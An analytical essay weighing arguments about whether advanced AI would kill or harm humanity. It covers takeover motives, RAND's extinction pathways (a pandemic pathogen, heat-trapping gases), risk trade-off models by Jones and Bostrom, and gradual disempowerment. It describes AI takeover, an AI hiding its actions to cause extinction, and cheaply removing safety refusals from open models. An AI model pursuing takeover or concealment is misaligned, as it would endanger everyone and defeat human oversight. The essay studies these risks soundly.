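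The argument depends mostly on the 85% estimate, and one reader who replied to Redwood Research could not go above 10–15%. The reader assigns about 1% to preferences that the AI picks up in training, about 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse who solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The reader's figure for training is low because getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake would require alignment work to go very well, in which case there would probably have been no takeover. Trade with aliens would require them to care about humans specifically and not accept a trillion other happy beings as a substitute.

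If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 10–15%, and a small motive is still enough four times in five, such motives protect people from industrial expansion in only 8–12% of takeovers, compared with about 70% in his estimate. Two people who agree about almost everything else, including how much AIs would lose by sparing humanity, could therefore disagree about whether the AIs' industry would kill nearly everyone or leave most people alive.

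In a discussion under the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter argued that if sparing people takes almost none of the AI's resources, a faint wish for them to live would outweigh what it could gain by killing them, but a faint wish for them to die could be just as decisive. The AI's need for resources therefore cannot settle whether it would kill people, and the fifth premise needs some account of what the AI would want for humans in particular.

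In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want". Even if it did, and spent a billionth of the universe on it, they think the result would probably still be bad, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. An AI that wanted to conserve humans might edit them, just as humans who want to conserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive.

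Even an undistorted preference could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations of the many ways to care slightly about humanity, not as predictions.

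This reply weakens Greenblatt's case for survival less than it appears to. In some of the examples everyone dies, but in others people live on in a terrible world that is cruel, stunted or run by someone else's values. Greenblatt's broad definition of death would cover some of these outcomes, such as drastic editing without consent, but not a permanent return to the morals of the 2020s. To show that a small motive would not keep people *alive*, Yudkowsky and Soares need their prior claim that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all.

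### Whether AI could kill everyone

Most of this dispute rests on the assumption that AIs would be able to cause extinction. MIRI supports this assumption by arguing that an ASI would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that experiments and construction would slow them down.

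A team at RAND, an American research organisation, looked instead at the physical obstacles. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by examining three ways an AI might kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

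The team thought some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter of a **nuclear war**, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

**Pathogens** were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

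**Climate change** could cause extinction if it were driven by certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to get the gases produced without international monitors stopping it.

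The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible. An AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer writes that it would fail if it lacked any of the four. He adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

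That last finding doesn't necessarily contradict MIRI's view that extinction is likely to be a side effect, because the two concern different scenarios. RAND's result is evidence about what an AI could do with weapons and chemicals that people already understand. Its three pathways do not include an AI economy that covers the planet in machinery, so it provides little evidence about what would happen after AIs had replaced human industry with their own.

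The obstacles also shrink if the AI has already taken control. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI in secure control could spend billions of years eliminating humanity. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. This is a good reply if the AI takes over before the killing starts. RAND's constraints matter more for an AI that attacks while people still run the world, and they give some reason to think such an attack would leave survivors.

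RAND also set a strict standard for extinction. A plague that killed 99.99% of humanity, or nearly eight billion people, would not meet it. Someone who accepts RAND's conclusion can therefore reject the claim that everyone will die and still accept the survival version of the argument if it says that most people will die.

### Extinction, deaths and takeover in numbers

We can see how much the choice of harm matters by applying Greenblatt's estimates to a population of eight billion and assuming, only for illustration, a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

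| Outcome | Probability | Share of people who die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 80% | None from takeover | 0 |
| Takeover with extinction | 5% | 100% | 400 million |
| Takeover without extinction | 15% | About 35% | About 420 million |

With a 20% chance of takeover and a 25% chance that a takeover causes extinction, the chance of extinction is 5%. If a takeover kills half of all people on average, expected deaths are 10% of everyone alive, or about 800 million people. Half of those expected deaths come from takeovers that humanity survives, so an argument about extinction alone leaves them out.

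An argument about deaths also leaves out any harm to people who survive a takeover. On these numbers, each person has roughly a 10% chance of dying in a takeover and another 10% chance of surviving one, and 15 of the 20 percentage points of takeover risk involve no extinction. The survivors might be rich, enslaved, or confined to a reserve. Some objections to takeover do not rest on death. Greenblatt expects that humans would be disempowered and the future much less good even without extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for a few happy humans to live in a "terrarium" while the AI ruined the rest of the universe.

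How much the survival version omits depends on who is right about the AIs' motives. If extinction followed 90% of takeovers instead of 25%, the same 20% chance of takeover would yield an 18% chance of extinction, leaving only a 2% chance of takeover without extinction. "Everyone dies" therefore covers nearly all the takeover cases for someone with MIRI's views, but only a quarter of them for someone with Greenblatt's.

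Published estimates often don't make this difference clear. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The person in the example above could therefore report a p(doom) of 5% or 20%, depending on the definition. Axios lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome", the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Some of that spread may come from different definitions of doom. Hinton also says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

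The same problem affects surveys of experts. AI Impacts reports that in its large survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent appeared to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, depending on the question's wording. Some respondents were asked about AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others were given a wording that specified "human inability to control" advanced AI as the cause. The second wording required a failure of operator control, but both groups could count a future in which everyone survived without power. The 5–10% is therefore weak evidence for the survival version, which needs an estimate for death alone.

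### Mass death while people keep control of their AIs

The survival version of the argument doesn't require a hostile AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether humans or runaway machines wield it. He thinks that because discussion usually focuses on rogue AI, people who find that scenario implausible dismiss the whole risk.

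Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades known vaccines. One real doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders came to believe that they should bring about the apocalypse themselves. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, the police found that the cult had enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that ASI would make groups like this much more competent.

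In this scenario the AI does exactly what the cultist asks, so the cultist has operator control throughout, and everyone else may die as a result. The argument no longer depends on Ngo's second and third premises, about the AIs' own goals. It depends instead on three others: that some cheap and easily made technology could kill most of humanity, that ASI would help people find it, and that someone would use it before anyone could build a defence. Bostrom calls the first of these the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", and knows of none so far. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise because they are built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Many of the scientists working towards them have publicly abandoned the research.

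Nielsen argues that even if developers train their systems to refuse such requests, others can remove the refusals. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and open-source groups will also want systems with fewer restrictions. Nielsen also argues that alignment work may increase the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up their development. If so, giving operators better control could lead to more deaths.

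Nielsen thinks the best response to his argument is that societies will cope as they usually have, by screening the equipment used to make viruses, policing dangerous groups and responding to problems as they arise, now with help from ASI. He grants that this has worked for thousands of innovations, but worries that ASI might produce dangerous discoveries faster than institutions can adapt. That is a reason for concern, but he does not show that attackers would stay ahead of defenders who have the same tools. RAND's work also suggests that a cult would struggle to kill everyone, since it would have to reach isolated communities after its own suppliers and members had started to die. Nielsen uses "existential risk" loosely enough to include hundreds of millions of deaths, and his argument is more convincing for deaths on that scale than for extinction.

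### The never-in-control objection to the survival version

The never-in-control objection has little force against either the takeover version or Nielsen's. Both pass the zero-steering test, because the deaths they predict are a loss whoever steers the future. A critic could try to extend the objection to survival by saying that humanity never controlled that either, since plagues and volcanoes have always threatened it and nobody decided that it would last this long. This may be true, but a person can lose her life even if she never controlled whether she would survive.

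An AI that killed everyone now alive would take decades of life from most of them and nearly a whole lifetime from the youngest, and extinction would also mean that no one came after them. It would be more promising to change the baseline, since everyone now alive will die eventually and the AI would only bring their deaths forward, but these losses would remain. Weighing the years lost against the years AI might add by curing diseases is a further calculation about benefits, and it does not depend on who controlled history.

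Hanson's point about changing values also has little force here. It might reduce the loss when people's distant descendants never exist, but not the loss to someone who is thirty when the AIs' industry makes the air unbreathable. A critic of the survival version has to dispute its other premises, above all that the AIs would have no reason to spare people, or examine the words "unable to stop them" in the fourth premise.

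## Rewriting the harm as damage to people's welfare

An AI future could be bad to live in even if nobody dies early. Garfinkel's version of this worry is that future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world, meaning that an unusually large share of their preferences go unfulfilled. He distinguishes a worse outcome from less freedom to choose the outcome, so by his account this would be a harm even if people were as free to choose as before.

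Early farmers, for example, were hungrier and sicker than the foragers before them, although nobody had any control over the future to lose. Assadi does not define an unchosen future as a bad one. Competition can also raise welfare, and whether it does is separate from whether anyone chose the result.

The farmers also illustrate a problem with Garfinkel's use of dissatisfaction to measure harm. A farmer's daughter born fifty generations after the change might have had bad teeth and a short life, but she may have been quite content because she had never known anything else. By Garfinkel's measure she lost little, even though her health was much worse than it would have been without the change. The same could happen with AI if the systems people live among also shape what they want. Anyone who restates the harm as lower welfare has to decide whether health, happiness or satisfied preferences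 matter, since an AI future could improve one and damage another.

A welfare version of the second-species argument keeps Ngo's first three premises and then continues:

4. The AIs will reshape the world to suit their own goals.
5. In that world, people's lives will go much worse than they otherwise would have.
6. So advanced AI will do people great harm.

Garfinkel points out that the harm doesn't require misaligned AI. Systems that do roughly what their users intend could still leave people dissatisfied, for instance if the users compete in ways that make everyone worse off. Whether or not the AI is misaligned, the fifth premise is incomplete until someone specifies which people it covers and what "otherwise" means.

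### Whose welfare, and compared with what

Suppose we could score how well a life goes from 0 to 10, where 0 is no better than being dead. The numbers below are invented, and nobody controls the direction of civilisation in any column.

| Average welfare of | Today | Future without advanced AI | Future with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Humans born later | – | 9 | 7 |
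| AIs, if they have welfare | – | – | 8 |

Someone who cares only about people alive now should welcome AI here, because it raises their welfare from 6 to 8. Whether AI harms humans born later depends on what their lives are compared with. Their welfare of 7 is better than life today, but worse than the 9 that later generations would have had without AI. If the AIs have welfare and there are a trillion of them, their lives could outweigh the loss to ten billion humans.

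Philosophers call the first of these outlooks *person-affecting*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) defines a person-affecting perspective as one that focuses on the interests of existing people, and an *impersonal* perspective as one that also considers all future generations that might exist. This distinction is a problem for Garfinkel's formulation, which is about future people. AI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born into an AI future would never have existed without it. Those people could not complain that AI had made *their* lives worse, so calling that future worse requires comparing different populations.

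The economics paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a single number, λ, to represent how much AI agents' welfare counts in a formula for total welfare. If λ is 0, which the paper calls the parasite view, AI is only a tool, and whatever AI agents consume for their own purposes is a pure loss. If λ is 1, which it calls the successor view, the agents are humanity's evolutionary descendants and their welfare counts. Even a collapse in human consumption is then acceptable if the agents do well enough to compensate. Two people could agree on every prediction about the economy and still disagree about whether the outcome was a catastrophe, because they chose different values of λ.

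### How much risk faster growth is worth

Economists have weighed the danger of AI against its benefits without mentioning control. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The models include consumption, the death rate and the risk of extinction.

Jones measures a person's well-being in a year as:

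u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with the current American average set to 1, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets ū to match American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption per person.

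Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If γ is 1, well-being starts at 6 and each year of growth adds 0.1. The expected loss each year is 1% of well-being, or 0.06 at the start, so the gamble is worth taking. People have more to lose as they get richer, and the expected loss equals the gain when well-being reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time consumption is about 55 times its starting level. The chance of surviving all 40 years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so a society with these preferences should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

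The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the danger is 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.1, so society should never start. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to illustrate the trade-off.

The result also changes if extra consumption loses its value faster. When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, so it starts at 6 and stays below 7 however rich people become. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%. Jones finds larger values of γ more plausible, partly because a γ of 1 or less would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

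In a second model, society faces all of the risk at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk that society should accept.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make so much difference because, in Jones's model, an additional year of life is worth as much to a person who already expects many years as to one who expects few. A second car adds less to someone's welfare than the first, but the hundred-and-fiftieth year of life adds as much as the fiftieth if consumption is the same. Extinction and medicine both change how many years people live, so the two trade off directly.

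### What changing the baseline does to Jones's results

Jones credits AI with the whole fall in the death rate. If ordinary medicine would have halved the death rate anyway, the lower rate belongs on both sides of Jones's comparison, and with γ at 2 the acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 4.3%. This changes only the life people would have had without AI, since the danger from AI and the life they would lead if it went well stay the same.

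Growth without AI has a similar effect, because people who expect to become richer anyway have less reason to gamble on AI. Jones gives a formula for the extreme case in which AI delivers infinite consumption immediately but does not lengthen lives. With γ at 2, society should accept a 14% risk if the economy would otherwise not grow. At Jones's assumed 2% growth, the figure is 7%, and at 4% growth it would be just under 5%.

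Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls, because extinction would be a greater loss. In the infinite-consumption case with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives.

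Jones illustrates this with a world in which the same number of babies are born each year and everyone lives equally long and well. Doubling lifespans there doubles the number of people alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double lifespans. Counting future generations can therefore favour a gamble that looks reckless, even though many people take those generations to be the main reason for caution about AI. The conclusion depends heavily on whether longer lives require taking the risk, or whether later generations could get them more safely by waiting.

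### Paying to make AI safer

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway. Jones starts from the value that American government agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

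How much to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade, even if people care only about themselves. If they also give some weight to a future population the size of today's, the figure rises to 29.5%.

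Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, counting only people alive now. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

The same economist can consistently tolerate an extinction risk above 25% in one paper and spend a sixth of the economy to reduce a 1% risk in the other, because the papers use different baselines. In the first, rejecting the risk means giving up AI and its benefits. In the second, people get AI either way and pay only to make it safer. Similarly, someone could rationally agree to a dangerous operation and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

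The second result is useful to people who want more caution but don't want to base their case on the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think arguments from the distant future go too far for a democratic government to use, because they would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

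### Why counting life-years can favour high risk

Bostrom argues in the 2026 paper that people alive today may have good reason to accept a dangerous transition to superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The baseline is not safe, he says, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

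His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it immediately. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever:

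(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People might also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the chance of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. Everyone's yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

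t\* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The formula then gives a wait of a little over nine years, by which time the chance has fallen to about 19%. Beyond that point, another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by dying of ordinary causes during that year.

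The best launch date varies even among people alive now. For someone with ten years to live instead of 40, and everything else unchanged, the best wait is about four months. For someone with 70 years left, it is about 14 years. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that a policy that prioritizes the worst off would therefore move faster. A date that suits a retired miner with lung disease could be far too early for the miner's granddaughter.

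Bostrom also tries less favourable assumptions. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so most people do not value 1,400 years at 35 times the value of 40. This lowers the acceptable risk considerably in the simple model, where someone who thought the longer life only twice as good would accept at most a 50% risk. In Bostrom's fuller models, valuing later years less makes longer waits optimal, but he finds that this rarely changes the general pattern of modest delays. He also allows that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer, the same baseline effect as in Jones's model.

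He tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis leaves out the impersonal perspective and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

Like Bostrom, the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that self-interest favours risk. It found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a danger of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a greater one.

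### What critics say the life-years leave out

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. People alive now have these preferences, so the objection doesn't require caring about the unborn for their own sake. Under Garfinkel's measure, which counts unfulfilled preferences, they would already be part of people's welfare.

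Bostrom replied that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may also want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This is a fair answer about families, but it doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom said belonged in a separate analysis. He also defended the person-affecting stance as one part of a more complex moral view, and said that governments do far more for living citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. Another participant answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive has a happy life.

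Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of humanity. Each person faces the same risk of dying in either case. Bostrom similarly says that his chance of doom can stand for the expected share of people who die. But if a tenth of humanity died, there would still be billions of people and their descendants. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two risks should not count equally, and that this could justify more caution.

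Another participant in the discussion pointed out that AI might lead to fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the most powerful systems. Bostrom's simple model leaves these out, and including even a moderate chance of them lowers the highest acceptable chance of extinction. For example, if there is a 20% chance that people live for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as the good outcome is good, the highest acceptable chance falls from 97% to 57%. That is still very high, but a worse fate or a greater chance of it would lower it further.

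In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom says he thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. When everyone's lives are at stake, he considers it unacceptably paternalistic for a planner to say that these people misunderstand their own interests. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection is partly about who decides, and it could hold even if the gamble would improve people's lives on average.

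### Hanson's argument that AIs are descendants

Hanson expects people's descendants to hold unfamiliar values with or without AI, and he denies that being replaced by AI would be a new kind of loss. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, he argues that future AIs are literally people's descendants, not a rival species. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not in DNA, for at least the last ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AIs tendencies towards friendship, laughter, music, law and liberty, and that AIs will pass many of these on to the AIs they build.

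Hanson compares AI with settling space. He considers a rule that nobody may leave Earth, because space is so large that its inhabitants would eventually outnumber and perhaps overpower those who stayed. He thinks this rule would be a mistake. Rivalry between Earth and space might make sense once both had inhabitants, but for now the future settlers are some of our descendants. He sees AIs as descendants too, who will spread into the space of possible minds.

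The argument has little bearing on death. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them and change the world, but not that their children may kill them. If we had good reason to think the settlers would bomb Earth, we would have reason to be careful about launching them, whoever their ancestors were. Hanson separately replies that AIs are unlikely to want to kill everyone, since developers monitor and test them closely and progress usually comes in small steps. If he is right, this reply works whether or not AIs are our descendants.

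Whether AI succession would lower welfare depends on whose welfare counts. Hanson has suggested that older minds, including the remaining humans, might retire to the margins and live off their investments, though he calls such hopes far from assured. If those humans ended up poor and miserable, the success of their descendants would not improve their own lives.

The AIs' own lives could offset the loss only if AIs have welfare and it is good. Inheriting human culture does not establish either. A library, for example, contains a great deal of human culture but has no welfare. Assadi mentions that competition could make digital minds enjoy their work more, or make them more afraid of performing badly. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, they might lose conscious experience altogether because it did not help them compete, which could leave a universe full of humanity's "descendants"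 in which no one's life goes well or badly.

Hanson's argument is strongest against the claim that AI would be catastrophic because values would change. If people's biological great-grandchildren would also have values that seem alien today, then AI is responsible only for the further change it causes, not for the entire difference from today's values.

Garfinkel accepts that values have changed a great deal but doubts that AI would be just another example of such change. He thinks human biology strongly favours some values over others, and that AI systems need not share these biases. Hunter-gatherers and office workers disagree about many things, but both tend to love their children and dislike pain. In reply, Hanson again points to how malleable human cultures are, and adds that AIs will in practice take on roles close to those of humans. How different AI values would be is an empirical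 question, which calling AIs "descendants" does not settle.

Hanson also argues that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones, so hostility to AIs would be an evolutionary mistake. But people have no obligation to want what natural selection favours. A couple who use contraception and spend their money on travel are also making an evolutionary mistake, but their lives may be going very well.

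### The disputes that replace the never-in-control objection

Jones's and Bostrom's models pass the zero-steering test unchanged because none of their equations has a term for steering. Showing that no generation had ever chosen its future would not change their numbers. Hanson's argument about succession is a stronger objection because it concerns what would have happened without AI, not whether anyone chose it. But it reduces the loss only where ordinary succession would have brought a similar loss.

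The welfare version can still be challenged on other grounds, some of which favour building AI sooner. In the earlier illustration, a possible takeover gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Bostrom's simple count of life-years implies that people alive now should accept that risk. Jones's model, with γ at 2, implies that they should refuse the same risk if AI brings only faster growth, accept it if AI also halves the death rate, and refuse it if medicine would have halved the death rate anyway.

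Advocates of caution can respond by counting people's wish for humanity to continue, by including fates worse than death, or by arguing that a slower route would bring most of the same benefits. The last response is probably the most promising because it also appeals to people who care only about those now alive. But it requires evidence that waiting would make AI safer quickly enough to justify the deaths that AI-driven medicine might have prevented in the meantime.

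## Arguments that need only human usefulness

Jones and Bostrom assume in their models that if AI does not kill people, they will enjoy the wealth and medicine it produces. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this, arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people to function. A government has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to feed villages if it needs soldiers from them. If AI can do the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken, and people could lose the schools and the food even if no AI seizes power.

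The paper applies the word "aligned" to institutions as well as AI systems. An institution is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. The paper makes six core claims:

1. Large social systems such as governments and economies shape the future. They are fairly well aligned with people today, but not automatically.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
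3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

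### Why economies, states and cultures have needed people

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so most of the economy is people making things for other people. A hospital pays a nurse because it needs her work, and farmers, hauliers and baristas supply her coffee because she can pay for it. Past machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.

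On this argument, competition would push firms to replace people with AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Students and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon supply, which makes people even easier to replace.

Governments have relied on their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the military and staff offices, and the paper attributes much of the growth of public education and political rights to this reliance. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. If most revenue came from AI companies and AI systems did most of the policing, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens, and they would have fewer ways to resist.

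The cultural mechanism is less familiar. Customs and ideologies spread from person to person, and those that badly damage the communities that hold them tend to disappear along with those communities, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. Once AIs also write, recommend and consume culture, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies then displayed the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can spread through machines, though Sydney's spread did little harm.

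Slave owners needed their slaves' work and still mistreated them, so usefulness doesn't guarantee good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which depended on people have revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that this dependence limited how badly people were treated, because a system that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses. Families and governments also care for people who will never be able to work, so usefulness isn't the only protection. A defender of their argument could reply that workers pay for that care and might not be able to keep paying if their work were no longer needed. Nobody has seen a society that needed no one's work, so we can't tell from history how much of the protection would remain.

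### How the systems weaken one another

If the economy stopped providing for people, the state might step in, but people would then depend more on the state just as it had less reason to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Suppose AI replaces most workers in a country, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but people now rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

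Wealth can also be used to influence policy and public opinion. The paper cites the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the laws they obtained would make them richer. A country that held back from replacing people might keep its institutions aligned but fall behind countries that didn't, so the most powerful economies could be those where people mattered least.

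These links between systems can also work in people's favour, as when voters force a company to stop polluting a river. The paper's argument therefore depends on harm spreading faster than correction. The reason it gives for expecting this is that the same incentive to replace people acts on all three systems at once.

### The argument without "influence" or "disempowerment"

The sixth core claim counts a lack of influence as part of the harm, which invites the never-in-control objection. We can restate the argument without it:

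1. Economies, states and cultures have provided for people largely because they needed human work, taxes, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will be able to supply most of what these systems need at lower cost.
3. Competition will lead firms and governments to use it, including many that would rather not.
4. Institutions that do not need people will have less reason to provide for them, and sometimes a reason to take what they have.
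5. Nobody will be in a position to restore the lost protection.
6. So most people will lose much of what they need to live well, and many may die.

This version passes the zero-steering test, because people still end up with less food, housing and safety than they had. The first premise is that people were useful, which they could have been without anyone choosing where civilisation was going.

A critic who uses the never-in-control objection against Ngo also gives some support to the fifth premise of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If humanity controlled its future, it might see the danger and choose another course. But if competition and chance determine what happens, as Garfinkel thinks they did when farming spread, nobody is in a position to stop them from making people unnecessary.

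This helps only to a limited extent, because restoring the protection may take much less than steering the future. An ordinary law that guaranteed everyone a pension might be enough, so the fifth premise also needs an argument that ordinary politics would fail. By the paper's own account, nobody planned the process that gave people schools and votes. New protections could also arise without planning, although nobody could rely on that.

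The test also separates two outcomes in the paper. In *absolute disempowerment*, which the argument above covers, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or become richer, while AI activity takes up a growing share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards its chosen ends. If directing resources means choosing civilisation's long-run course, the objection applies in full. They are less sure about the cultural equivalent, in which human art flourishes at the margins of a mostly machine-made culture, and say it is not obviously bad in itself.

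### How pay could fall below the cost of living

Wages are the simplest way for people to lose what they need. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, model an economy in which machines can do any job a person can:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is total output, K is capital such as factories and offices, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Adding H and M together treats them as interchangeable. In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals the output that one more worker would add. Each new machine raises output but makes labour less scarce, which lowers human pay and raises the return to capital.

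Suppose output is proportional to the square root of capital times labour, and capital is fixed. There are 100 people, who each earn $40,000 a year and need $15,000 to live. A machine that does one person's work costs $5,000 a year to run. These numbers are invented.

| Machines | Yearly pay per person | Total output | Share of output paid as human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $8 million | 50% |
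| 300 | $20,000 | $16 million | 12.5% |
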